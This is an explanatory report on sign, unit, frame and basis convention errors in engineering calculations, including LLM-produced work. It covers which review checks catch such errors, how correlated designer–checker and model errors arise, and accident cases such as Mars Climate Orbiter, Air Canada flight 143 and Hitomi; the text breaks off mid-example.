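# Convention errors in AI-produced engineering work: safety consequences and safeguards

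## What an engineering convention is and how engineers check work

An engineering convention is an agreed choice that physics does not dictate but that determines what a number means. For example, to find the currents in an electric circuit, an engineer draws an arrow around each loop (a "mesh"), writes an equation for the voltages around that loop, and solves the equations for the mesh currents. The arrow can point either way. If one engineer draws it clockwise and gets +2 A, another who draws it anticlockwise gets −2 A, and both have described the circuit correctly. The sign can cause errors when the number is used without the arrow's direction. A battery controller that takes positive current to mean charging will treat −2 A as discharging and act accordingly, even if the engineer meant charging.

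A convention error is a result that would be right under some other convention but is wrong or misleading under the one in force. Engineers have always made such errors. The same kind of error also occurs in the calculations, simulation models and control code that engineers now get from large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text.

### The main families

Signs and polarities come first, because they are the easiest to get wrong. All About Circuits, an online electronics textbook, works through a two-loop circuit that leads to these equations:

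6I₁ + 2I₂ = 28
2I₁ + 3I₂ = 7

The solution is I₁ = 5 A and I₂ = −1 A. Reversing the second arrow changes the sign of every I₂ term, so the equations become 6I₁ − 2I₂ = 28 and 2I₁ − 3I₂ = 7, and I₂ becomes +1 A. *Mesh Analysis*, a University of Saskatchewan textbook chapter, explains that, in general, reversing one loop multiplies a column of the matrix of equations by −1, and moving the voltages to the other side of one equation does the same to a row. One circuit therefore has many equally valid sets of equations. The chapter warns that sign errors are very easy to make without a consistent approach, and recommends drawing every loop in the same direction.

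A minus sign in the answer means that the real current runs against the arrow, so the number alone does not give the direction. All About Circuits concludes that its −1 A current flows clockwise. EC Studio Systems also gets −1 A in what appears to be the same worked example, but concludes that the current flows counter-clockwise. A thread on the All About Circuits forum, *Possible error in Vol. 1, Ch. 10, Mesh Circuit Method and Analysis*, suggests a possible reason. A reader thought that some arrows in the e-book were backwards, and another member replied that the tutorials use the electron-flow model, in which arrows follow the negatively charged electrons and so point the opposite way to conventional current. That would explain the disagreement if only one version of the example uses electron flow.

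Power also has a sign. Under the passive sign convention, which most circuit analysis uses, the current arrow points into a component's positive terminal, and positive power means that the component absorbs energy. A battery that delivers 24 W therefore has a power of −24 W, although people would ordinarily call it 24 W. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Conventions concerning electric circuits* (2018) sets out rules for signs, reference directions and reference polarities.

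Units are the second family of conventions. The *Guide for the Use of the International System of Units (SI)*, published by the US standards institute NIST, defines the value of a quantity as a number multiplied by a unit, written A = {A}[A], so the number {A} alone is not the value. Omitting the dot from m · s⁻¹ (metres per second) gives ms⁻¹, which means "per millisecond" and measures a different kind of quantity. The guide also recommends writing "0 V to 5 V" rather than "0 − 5 V", because a reader could mistake the dash for a minus sign.

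Coordinate frames and reference levels set where zero is and which way the axes point. Many aircraft calculations use a vertical axis that points down, so a climbing aircraft has a negative vertical velocity. A surveyor's vertical axis points up, so the same climb is positive. Voltage also needs a reference point. The positive terminal of a car battery is at 12 V when measured from the negative terminal and at 0 V when measured from itself.

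Two quantities can have the same name and unit but measure different things because they have a different basis. For example, absolute pressure is measured from a perfect vacuum, while gauge pressure is measured from the pressure of the surrounding air, about 14.7 psi. According to Nuclear Power Training's *Pressure Scales*, the gauge scale came about because almost all pressure gauges register zero when open to the atmosphere. An exercise in a laboratory textbook from Milne Publishing is to decide whether the 35 psi in a tyre is gauge or absolute. It is gauge, so the air inside is at 49.7 psi absolute. Someone who mistook the 35 psi for absolute pressure would conclude that the tyre is only 20.3 psi above the outside air.

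Labels don't always prevent confusion between gauge and absolute pressure, because labelling habits are themselves conventions. WIKA, a maker of pressure instruments, explains in *Absolute and relative pressure* that Europeans label only absolute ranges ("bar abs"), while Americans always label the type (psig or psia). A European reader would therefore take "10 bar" to mean gauge pressure, while an American reader would see a missing label. NIST's rules don't allow such suffixes on units at all, because information about a quantity belongs with the quantity's symbol.

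Concrete strength has the same problem, but the discrepancy is less obvious. Laboratories crush either cylinders or cubes, and the same concrete gives a lower figure as a cylinder. European strength classes include both numbers, so C25/30 means 25 N/mm² on a cylinder and 30 on a cube (DESOI, *Compressive strength*). *Cylinder Strength versus Cube Strength* (Wong, 2013) describes the difficulty for Hong Kong, where the government planned to adopt the European design codes. Most formulas in those codes use cylinder strength, but local laboratories commonly test 100 mm cubes. Using results from 119 cubes and 119 cylinders, Wong found that cylinder strength was about 0.78 of cube strength for concrete up to 80 MPa. Wong acknowledged that the sample was small, but the ratio was within about 2% of the European one. An engineer who puts a cube result of 40 MPa into a formula that requires cylinder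 strength therefore overstates the concrete's strength by 28%, because its cylinder strength is only about 31 MPa. Cube size also matters, because 100 mm cubes test on average about 5% stronger than 150 mm cubes.

Structural loads can be stated with or without a safety margin. AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016), the main American steel design document, allows two methods. In load and resistance factor design, the engineer multiplies the expected loads by factors that are mostly above 1 and reduces the strength of the steel by another factor. In allowable strength design, the engineer leaves the loads unchanged and takes the whole margin off the strength. Either method is safe when used throughout, but mixing them is not. For example, if the load factor is 1.6, an expected load of 100 kN should enter a load and resistance factor calculation as 160 kN. An engineer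 who enters 100 kN has used the correct expected load but lost a large part of the margin. Simpson Strong-Tie, which makes structural connectors, lists nominal strengths, factored design strengths and service load limits as separate values for its products.

The last family is drawing rules. NIST notes that certain kinds of engineering drawing customarily give all dimensions in millimetres, so anyone who knows the custom reads a bare "250" as 250 mm. Rules also govern where views are placed. European drawings usually put the view from the left to the right of the front view, while American drawings usually put it to the left. A workshop that reads one as the other can make a mirror image of the part.

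### Three meanings of "numerically correct"

An engineer who calls an answer numerically correct may mean only that its magnitude is right. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in LLM mathematics, counts a mistake as a sign error only if flipping the sign of the first wrong value in the answer would make that value right. When the size of the number is off too, the study classes the mistake as an arithmetic error. Ravishankara (2026) uses much the same test to label sign-convention errors in *CircuChain*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) for circuit analysis. Such an error can directly injure someone. Ravishankara points out that a reversed sign in a control system can turn negative feedback, which pulls the system back towards its target, into positive feedback, which pushes it further away.

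Some sign errors have nothing to do with conventions. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), which tests LLMs on matrix problems, records a case in which GPT-4o had to work out 0·(−2) − 5·(−5). It dropped a minus sign and got −25 instead of +25, which is wrong under any convention. Of the 33 sign errors on the benchmark's smallest matrices, 16 were multiplication slips like this one. Both kinds of error are equally bad for the machine that receives the number, but they need different remedies. A clearer specification may prevent a convention error but won't prevent a dropped minus sign. A reviewer has to look at the working to tell which kind of error occurred, because the final answer doesn't show it.

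"Numerically correct" can also mean the right value in another unit, frame or basis. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis* (2025), which had LLMs mark students' work, contains a harmless example. The expected cost was $0.264 and the student had written 26.4 cents. These are equal, but if someone drops the unit and types 26.4 into a field that holds dollars, the cost becomes a hundred times too high. Someone will probably notice a hundredfold error in an electricity bill, but may not notice a 28% overstatement in the strength of concrete, which would leave the structure weaker than its designer believes. This kind of error can therefore injure people too, though usually only after a second step in which someone loses the label or the next user assumes a different one.

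Finally, an engineer or AI system can reach the right value by a method other than the one required. In the same homework study, a student calculated power as current times voltage, while the official solution used current squared times resistance. GPT-4o correctly accepted the answer, since both formulas are valid. CircuChain is stricter because its tasks name the method. One set requires Kirchhoff's voltage law, under which the voltages around a loop add up to zero, and the other requires Kirchhoff's current law, under which the currents into a junction equal the currents out. Either law gives the same currents when correctly applied, but Ravishankara still counts using the wrong one as an error, called a method violation.

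A method violation mainly harms traceability. A reviewer cannot match the steps to the specification, and an engineer who has to modify the design years later cannot tell where the number came from. This is less serious than a motor that turns the wrong way, but the choice of method can also affect safety. A project may ask for a second method to catch mistakes in the first, and a calculation that silently repeats the first method removes that protection. When the required method is a design rule with its own safety margin, as with the two ways of designing steel, following the other rule for part of the work changes how strong the structure has to be.

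### Why a language model might get conventions wrong

An LLM learns from text, and most technical text follows the usual conventions of its field, often without stating them. The model may plausibly learn to use the most common convention by default. This works well on textbook problems, but it could fail on a project with a declared convention (one stated in the task, specification or interface document) if that convention is unusual. The model would then solve the problem correctly but report the answer in the wrong convention. Ravishankara suggests something similar, that models may form strong expectations about standard conventions and that these may override the instructions in the prompt. The paper offers this as a plausible interpretation and does not claim to have shown the cause.

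Unstated conventions are a separate problem. A new engineer in a German office soon learns that "bar" there means gauge pressure. An LLM given only the drawing has to guess, and its training text may well use "bar" for both gauge and absolute pressure, just as the web has two versions of the same circuit with the current drawn in opposite directions.

All this is a hypothesis, but it can be tested. If habit causes the errors, they should be common where the declared convention differs from the usual one and rare where the two agree. If models just drop minus signs occasionally, errors should be about equally common in both cases, and more common in longer calculations. When a task leaves the convention unstated, several answers may fit its wording, so tests should instead measure whether the system states its assumption or asks.

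### The ordinary chain of safeguards

Engineering offices check work in several stages so that they don't depend on one person getting every sign right. The engineer who did the calculation checks it first, often with a rough hand calculation to see whether the computer's result is plausible. A second engineer then reviews the work. Riskier projects also get an independent check by a person, method or tool that does not rely on the original work. In some fields, professional rules sort projects into categories that set how independent the checker must be. For CircuChain's answer key, for example, Ravishankara solved each circuit once with a circuit simulator and once with a separately written program, and required the two answers to agree. Engineers then test the physical product or finished software, for instance by applying a known input and watching which way the output moves. Finally,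 the responsible engineer, the qualified person who is accountable for the work, approves it. If the office wants to rely on a software tool's output without fully checking it, a safety standard may first require evidence that the tool can be trusted, which engineers call tool qualification.

In practice, people skip some of these checks. *What we're learning from CROSS*, the Institution of Structural Engineers' review of a voluntary scheme for reporting safety problems in buildings, describes a case in which nobody had checked the concept behind the computer model or its results, done a basic hand calculation, or reviewed the model independently. No experienced engineer had overseen the final drawings either. CROSS has published more than 1,000 safety reports in over twenty years, and the Institution finds that inadequate checking is a common theme in them.

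## How a convention error spreads and which checks miss it

A wrong sign or unit causes harm only when a builder, a controller or another calculation uses the number. Fairly simple mathematics can show what happens next and which of the usual checks could have detected the error, but finding out how often any of this happens requires counting real errors or running tests.

### Three illustrations

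The following examples are illustrations with round numbers, and none of them describes a real project.

Suppose a controller has to hold a machine part at a target position. Let x be the part's distance from the target in metres, and let the controller choose the part's velocity u, so that x changes at the rate x′ = u. A sensible rule is u = −kx, which moves the part towards the target, and faster the further away it is. With k = 2 per second and a starting distance of 0.01 m, the solution is x(t) = 0.01e^(−2t). After 3 seconds the distance is about 0.000025 m, or a fortieth of a millimetre.

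If someone reverses the sign, the rule becomes u = +kx and the solution becomes x(t) = 0.01e^(2t). The deviation then doubles about every 0.35 seconds and reaches about 4.0 m after 3 seconds if nothing stops the part. An error in the size of k is much milder. With k = 1 instead of 2, the part would still return, but more slowly, and the deviation after 3 seconds would be about 0.0005 m.

A reversed loop can also pass a poorly chosen test. If a simulation starts with the part exactly on target and nothing disturbs it, x stays at zero under both rules. If the sensor and the motor both have the wrong polarity, the two errors cancel and the loop works, but a technician who later corrects only one of them makes it unstable. Ravishankara recommends explicit verification wherever engineers turn LLM output into control logic or other sign-sensitive code, but adds that CircuChain is not a control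 benchmark. Its error rates therefore don't measure how often LLMs reverse a control loop.

The second example is a cantilever slab, such as a balcony, supported along one edge only. If it carries 10 kN/m² and sticks out 2 m, the bending moment at the support is 10 × 2²/2 = 20 kNm for each metre of width. The load bends the free edge down, which stretches the top of the slab and squeezes the bottom. Concrete resists squeezing well but cracks easily when stretched, so the steel bars have to go near the top. The size of the moment determines how much steel the slab needs, and its sign determines which face the steel goes in. An ordinary floor between two supports sags in the middle and needs its steel at the bottom. If the sign gets lost and the next user assumes sagging, the correct amount of steel goes in the bottom of the balcony slab instead of the top.

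Whether the slab then fails depends on the concrete alone. A slab 200 mm thick has a section modulus (a measure of how well its shape resists bending) of 1000 × 200²/6, or about 6.67 million mm³ per metre of width. If we assume the concrete has a tensile strength of 2.9 MPa, the top cracks at a moment of about 19.3 kNm/m. The actual moment is 20 kNm/m, so the slab cracks and nothing then carries the tension.

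The slab may not fail immediately. If concrete weighs 25 kN/m³, the slab's own weight accounts for 5 of the 10 kN/m² and produces a moment of only 10 kNm/m, so the slab would stand when the builders removed the props. It would crack only when the total load reached about 9.7 kN/m², perhaps the first time the balcony was full of people.

Engineers can't rely on one sign to mean "steel at the top", because software makers use different conventions. In a worked cantilever example from the structural software maker ENERCALC, a moment of −6.381 kip-ft/ft (about 28 kNm/m) goes with top steel. RISA's *How are Cantilevered Slabs designed?* explains that its program assumes a positive moment along a cantilever, which makes the top bars continuous. Software may also choose the face automatically. According to Bentley, its program RAM Concept puts certain minimum reinforcement on the tension face, so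 if the moment near a column has the opposite sign from the usual one, the steel there can end up at the bottom of the slab. Bentley is describing correctly calculated moments, but the same rule would presumably put steel in the wrong face if a user had entered a load with the wrong sign.

The third example is a correction. Suppose a pressure gauge reads 0.3 bar too low, showing 4.7 bar when the true pressure is 5.0 bar. Adding 0.3 gives the right answer. Subtracting 0.3 gives 4.4 bar, which is wrong by 0.6 bar. In general, applying a correction d with the wrong sign leaves an error of 2d, whereas applying no correction leaves an error of d. This happened with the height correction for the bridge at Laufenburg. A discrepancy of exactly twice a known correction therefore suggests that someone applied the correction backwards.

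If a system repeats the correction automatically, the error doubles each round, because the system measures the remaining error and adds it instead of subtracting it. An error of d becomes 2d, then 4d, and after ten rounds 1,024d. The runaway controller fails in the same way, but continuously instead of in steps.

### What gets lost at a hand-off

In all three examples, the person who first produced the number probably knew what it meant. The error starts when somebody copies the number without its unit, arrow or frame. A slab calculation that read "20 kNm/m, tension on top" might then read only "20". That could describe a slab that needs top steel or one that needs bottom steel, and no arithmetic on the number can show which. Checking the sign would have taken a few seconds before the hand-off, but afterwards the checker needs another source of information.

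Common sense is sometimes enough to catch a convention error. An experienced engineer who sees a balcony on the drawing knows that gravity pulls it down and that the reinforcing steel belongs at the top. Common sense helps much less with a mesh current, whose arrow could have been drawn in either direction, or with a position in a robot's coordinates.

Kate, Chinn and colleagues (2021), in *PhysFrame*, point out that a location such as (1, 2, 3) means nothing unless we know its coordinate frame. They studied programs that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework for robot software. By convention, the axes of a robot's body in ROS point forward, left and up, while those of a camera's optical frame point right, down and forward. In the camera's frame, (1, 2, 3) is therefore an object 1 m to the right, 2 m down and 3 m ahead. If a program reads the same numbers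 in the body frame, it places the object 1 m ahead, 2 m to the left and 3 m up. If the two frames share an origin, the correct body coordinates are (3, −1, −2). Both the correct and incorrect positions are then about 3.7 m away, so a check on distance alone would miss the mistake.

A simple commercial robot may have up to 81 coordinate frames, according to Kate and colleagues. Even the vocabulary for describing them can mislead. ROS developers say that a transform goes "from" a parent frame "to" a child frame, but programs use it to convert measurements from the child frame to the parent frame.

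Kate and colleagues' main example is code that connects ROS to ORB-SLAM2, a program that builds a map from a robot's camera images. ORB-SLAM2 uses axes that point right, down and forward. The connecting code had to convert ROS coordinates into that orientation, move from the camera's position to the map, and convert the result back. The programmer left out the last step. Every component that used the result would have received plausible numbers in the wrong orientation. The researchers say this could be devastating if a robot relied mainly on its camera.

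Structural software has hand-offs of this kind too, sometimes inside one product. According to Oasys' *RC Slab Sign Convention*, the slab-design module treats compression and sagging moments as positive. GSA, the analysis program that supplies the module with data, uses a different convention, and the interface converts between them. An engineer who copies the numbers by hand, or asks an LLM to write a script that does so, has to convert them separately. If someone who knows about the difference flips the signs before using the interface, the numbers are converted twice and end up wrong again. StructurePoint's *Solution Methods* describes another program, in which the vertical axis points downwards, and warns that the positive loads in its figure may not match typical sign conventions.

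One remedy is to label each number with its convention. ROS messages do this with a field that names the data's coordinate frame. A label helps only if the next person or program reads it, and it can be wrong. But even a wrong label gives a checker something to compare with the specification.

### Which check finds which error

Each of the usual checks compares the result with a different thing, and that determines which errors it can find. The entries in the table are based on this reasoning, not on trials.

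| Check | Wrong unit | One reversed sign | All signs reversed | Wrong basis, small factor | Wrong frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensional analysis with units written out | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rough estimate of magnitude | Finds large factors only | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| Equilibrium | Finds it if only some values are affected | Finds it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Usually finds it if only some values are affected |
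| Recalculation with the convention taken from the work under review | Misses it | Finds a slip but not a misread convention | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Recalculation with the convention taken from the specification | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |

Dimensional analysis means carrying the units through an equation and checking that both sides agree. It catches a force added to a moment. It can't catch a reversed sign, because kx and −kx have the same unit, and it can't tell gauge pressure from absolute pressure or cube strength from cylinder strength. It can catch a mix-up between two units of the same quantity only if the engineer writes out the actual units. Pound-force seconds and newton seconds, which a contractor and NASA's navigators mixed up on the Mars Climate Orbiter, both measure impulse, so a check that looks only at the kind of quantity would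 accept either.

Software can automate part of this. *SA4U* (2022), a paper on finding unit errors in programs, describes several earlier tools. Osprey checks C programs but requires programmers to add unit labels by hand. Phys tries to infer unstated units from variable names. PhysFrame extends Phys to cover coordinate frames, because a unit checker can't detect that two positions in metres use different axes.

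Kate and colleagues tested PhysFrame on 180 public ROS projects. It flagged 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 were real, so about one warning in five was false. They reported 52 to developers of recently active projects and received 18 replies, 15 of which confirmed or fixed the problem. The study shows that frame errors survive in published code and that software can find some of them, but the total is unknown because nobody knows how many the tool missed. PhysFrame depends on ROS's standard conventions, so engineers can't apply it directly to other software.

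A rough estimate of magnitude catches a misplaced decimal point or millimetres used in place of metres, but it misses any error smaller than its own uncertainty. A hand calculation accurate only to within a factor of two can't reveal the 28% error from mistaking cube strength for cylinder strength. A rough estimate also misses sign errors if the engineer compares only magnitudes, which is natural when checking whether an answer is "about right".

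An equilibrium check uses the fact that the forces on a structure at rest add up to zero. On the example slab, the load pushes down with 20 kN per metre of width and the support pushes up with the same force. If up is positive, the sum is −20 + 20 = 0. If one sign is wrong, the sum is 40 or −40 and the engineer can see the error. But if both are reversed, the sum is still zero (20 − 20), as it would be for any set of balanced forces. The check therefore shows that the signs agree with each other, but not that they follow the project's convention. It also can't detect a sign that someone loses later, when copying a correct moment into the reinforcement design.

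Even repeating the whole calculation can miss a convention error, depending on where the checker gets the convention. Suppose the first page of the slab calculation wrongly describes the 20 kNm/m as a sagging moment. A checker who starts from that page will also put the steel at the bottom, and the two calculations will agree because both contain the same error, even if the arithmetic is right. A checker who starts from the specification and the drawing has a chance to notice the difference, provided that the specification states the convention correctly.

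British procedures for highway structures give the checker such a source. Under Essex Highways' *Technical Approval of Third Party Structures Guidance for Applicants*, the process starts with a document that settles the form of the structure, the traffic loads, the technical standards and the category of check. In the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025, since superseded) also required the designer to agree the design criteria with the checker before submitting them for approval. The checker can then compare the calculation with criteria recorded separately from it. But if the designer and checker agree on a wrong criterion, both will apply it.

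### When designer and checker share a blind spot

A shared blind spot is an error that designer and checker both miss for the same reason. Its effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of calculations that contain an error. Suppose that a fraction c of these errors lies in a blind spot that both of two checks share, so neither can find them. Each check finds any other error with probability d, independently of the other check. An error outside the blind spot then gets past one check with probability 1 − d and past both with probability (1 − d)². Adding the two groups gives

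undetected rate = p[c + (1 − c)(1 − d)²]

For p = 0.05 and d = 0.9, the rate is 0.0005 with no blind spot and about 0.0104 with c = 0.2. In 10,000 calculations, 500 would contain an error. With no blind spot, 5 of those errors would get through. With c = 0.2, 104 would get through, including all 100 in the blind spot and 4 of the other 400. These inputs are assumed, not measured, so the actual rates could be different.

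More checks of the same kind hardly help. With c = 0.2, one check leaves 140 errors in the 10,000 calculations, two leave 104, and no number of further checks can bring the number below 100. Better checks don't help much either, since raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 still leaves about 100 errors. The only way to get below 100 is to reduce c, for example by having someone work from a different source or test the finished product.

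Part of the increase from 5 missed errors to 104 comes from the blind spot making each check weaker on its own. With c = 0.2, a single check finds 72% of all errors instead of 90%. Two independent checks that each found 72% would miss about 39 errors. The rest of the increase, from 39 to 104, comes from the two checks sharing the blind spot.

Specialists in human reliability have used a similar formula for over forty years. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), developed for nuclear power plants, estimates how likely an operator is to fail at one action after failing at the one before. If k is the usual chance of failure and a is the degree of dependence, the chance of failing again is a + (1 − a)k. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) explains that the THERP handbook sets a at 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for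 moderate and 50% for high, with no documented basis for these values.

The two formulas are consistent, with a corresponding to the chance that an error missed by the first check lies in the blind spot, which is c/[c + (1 − c)(1 − d)]. For c = 0.2 and d = 0.9, this chance is about 71%, well above THERP's value for high dependence, so a blind spot of 20% is a pessimistic assumption by THERP's standards. If each check instead found 90% of all errors, about 27 errors in 10,000 calculations would get through with 50% dependence between the checks, and about 7 with 5% dependence.

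Yang and Park tried to measure *a* from student operators' mistakes on a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, so the numbers are very uncertain. Operating a reactor is also a different task from checking a design. The results give some reason to doubt that 5% is a safe assumption, but they don't provide a value to use for engineering reviews.

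A software experiment gives stronger evidence that independent work can fail together. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to separately write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student's program gave correct results in more than 99% of a million tests, and six never failed. But in 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. The programs' individual failure rates imply that this would have happened in only about 126 tests if the failures had been independent.

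About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Some came from the same misunderstanding of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer dealt with only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from an unclear specification. One explanation they suggest is that compilers and tests catch most individual slips, while misconceptions that several people share are harder to find. If so, convention errors may also be hard to find, because a mistaken belief about which way is positive is closer to a misconception than to a slip.

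The experiment drew criticism from supporters of the method it tested, in which several versions of a program run side by side and vote on the answer. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. They had also limited their original conclusion, writing that the result might not extend to other programs and that voting could still improve reliability, though by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A project that needs extremely low failure rates therefore can't simply measure c and show that it is small enough.

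Different LLMs also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. None of these numbers is a value of c, because answering a question wrongly is different from missing an error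 in someone else's answer, but they make it hard to assume that c is zero for two LLMs.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a design check. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one LLM, then had that model and others review them. Two reviews by the original model, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. This suggests that the two models miss partly different errors. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the other model alone, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the records of the original model's reviews, because they don't include its raw output.

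Evidence conflicts on whether an LLM can check its own work by starting afresh. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct when the same errors come from outside, with an average blind spot of 64.5%. This suggests that presenting the work as someone else's should help a great deal. In Song's experiment, however, reviews in a new session scored only slightly better than reviews in the original conversation (28.6% against 27.1% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms), and the difference was not statistically significant.

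Starting a new session doesn't change the model's training. If an LLM reverses a sign because it defaults to the textbook convention, it may default to the same convention when it reviews the result. Requiring a different LLM to do the check would help only if the second model didn't have the same default, and two models trained on much the same textbooks may well share it.

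## What accident investigations found

None of the five accidents and near misses in this section involved an LLM. The latest happened in 2020, and in every case people chose the units, copied the signs or connected the cables. In four cases, investigators traced the error from its origin to the loss and asked why nobody had caught it. The information on the fifth, which involved a bridge, comes from a magazine account.

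### Two unit errors

Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite, left Earth on 11 December 1998. On 23 September 1999 it fired its main engine to slow down and enter orbit around Mars. About four minutes later it passed behind the planet, and NASA never heard from it again.

In the Mars Climate Orbiter accident, the convention at fault was the unit of impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressing unevenly on its one-sided solar array gradually sped the wheels up, so small thrusters occasionally fired to let them slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required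 newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software would have read a firing of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, as 10 newton-seconds.

Each error was small, but the firings came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They had assumed the spacecraft would behave much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar arrays. Engineers had planned to turn the new spacecraft 180° every day to cancel the effect of the sunlight, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

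For the first four months, the navigators couldn't use the file because it had formatting errors, so they estimated the effect of each firing from emails about when it had happened. Within about a week of starting to use the file in April 1999, they could see that it understated the effect of the firings. They couldn't easily measure by how much, because they tracked the spacecraft through the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows movement towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that line. They also discussed the problem by email instead of entering it in the project's formal system for reporting anomalies.

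As the spacecraft approached Mars, the estimates of how close it would pass kept falling:

| When the navigators made the estimate | Lowest altitude on the first pass |
|---|---|
| Plan for the last course correction, 8 September | 226 km |
| The week before arrival | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before the engine fired | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the unit corrected | 57 km |

The project team believed that the spacecraft could survive down to 80 km. The last estimate before arrival put it 30 km above that limit, but it was actually heading 23 km below it. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit but had never prepared or tested one. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later.

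An end-to-end test of the ground software, with its output checked against the interface specification, should have caught the error. The board found no sign that anyone had run one. The spacecraft's own computer also calculated the velocity changes, correctly and in metric units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators learned of this only long after launch. The board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem.

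The board wrote its first report in a hurry because another spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, was due to land that December. The board recommended that the lander's team check the units throughout the project and audit all data passing between the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which did the navigation, and the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics. It also recommended that the people who used the ground software sign off on it, and that the team compare the main navigation method with others. The board's second report (NASA, 2000) dealt with project management across the agency and included a checklist for review boards.

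Air Canada flight 143 ran short of fuel through a similar mix-up. On 23 July 1983 a new Boeing 767 was flying from Montreal to Edmonton with blank fuel gauges, so the crews had worked out its fuel load by hand using drip sticks, which show the depth of fuel in the tanks. The 767 was a metric aircraft in a fleet that otherwise used imperial units. Its drip-stick readings had to be converted from centimetres to litres and then from litres to weight, according to an extract from the official report republished by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2024). The error was in the second conversion, which used the fuel's density in pounds per litre as if it were in kilograms per litre.

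Jet fuel weighs about 0.8 kg, or 1.764 pounds, per litre. If a flight needs 20,000 kg, for example, the correct volume is 20,000 ÷ 0.8 = 25,000 litres. Dividing by 1.764 instead gives about 11,340 litres. The calculation still shows 20,000 kg on board, but that volume weighs only about 9,070 kg, or 45% of the amount required.

According to Code7700, an aviation site that quotes the official report, the aircraft was at 41,000 feet when the first low-pressure warning appeared, and both engines failed within minutes. By then it was at 35,000 feet, 65 miles from Winnipeg and 45 miles from Gimli, a disused military airfield. The captain, who was also a glider pilot, glided the airliner to a landing at Gimli. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 767-233 C-GAUN, Saturday 23 July 1983* lists 69 people on board and no deaths.

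Working fuel gauges would have exposed the error before take-off. Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, found that departing with blank gauges was illegal under Air Canada's minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of order when an aircraft departs. Lockwood also criticised the company for introducing a metric aircraft into a non-metric fleet and for not making anyone responsible for calculating the fuel load.

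Checking whether the number was physically possible might also have helped. Air Canada's fuel form used the term "specific gravity", which is the ratio of a substance's density to that of water, so it has no unit. Jet fuel floats on water, so its specific gravity must be below 1, and 1.76 is impossible. But someone who sees just a number in the usual box on a form has little reason to consider whether fuel floats. Air Canada later removed the term from the form.

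Lockwood compared Air Canada's practices with those of nine other airlines and recommended that Air Canada standardise its fleet. According to Mad About Planes (2024), an aviation blog, this meant converting every aircraft to metric units immediately, because a mixed fleet was more dangerous than an all-metric or all-imperial one. Lockwood also called for drip sticks marked in kilograms, which would remove the need for conversion, and for fuellers to confirm the load independently.

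### Three reversals

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* gives its cost as $273 million. A reversed sign probably turned an earlier, recoverable fault into the loss of the satellite.

Hitomi extended a long boom in orbit, which changed its mass distribution, so the control software needed new thruster settings. An operator at a support company prepared them on 25 February with two programs. The first produced a table of coefficients that determine how long each of four thrusters fires to turn the satellite in a given direction. It wrote the coefficients for negative turning forces (torques) as negative numbers, but the second program required every coefficient to be positive. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) shows that six of the twelve non-zero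 coefficients were negative, and that the operator typed them in with their minus signs.

In JAXA's simplified example, the control system commands a torque of −100 around the satellite's Z-axis. With the correct coefficients, thrusters 2 and 4 each fire for 100 units of time. With the wrong ones, the calculated times for the four thrusters are 0, −100, 0 and −100.

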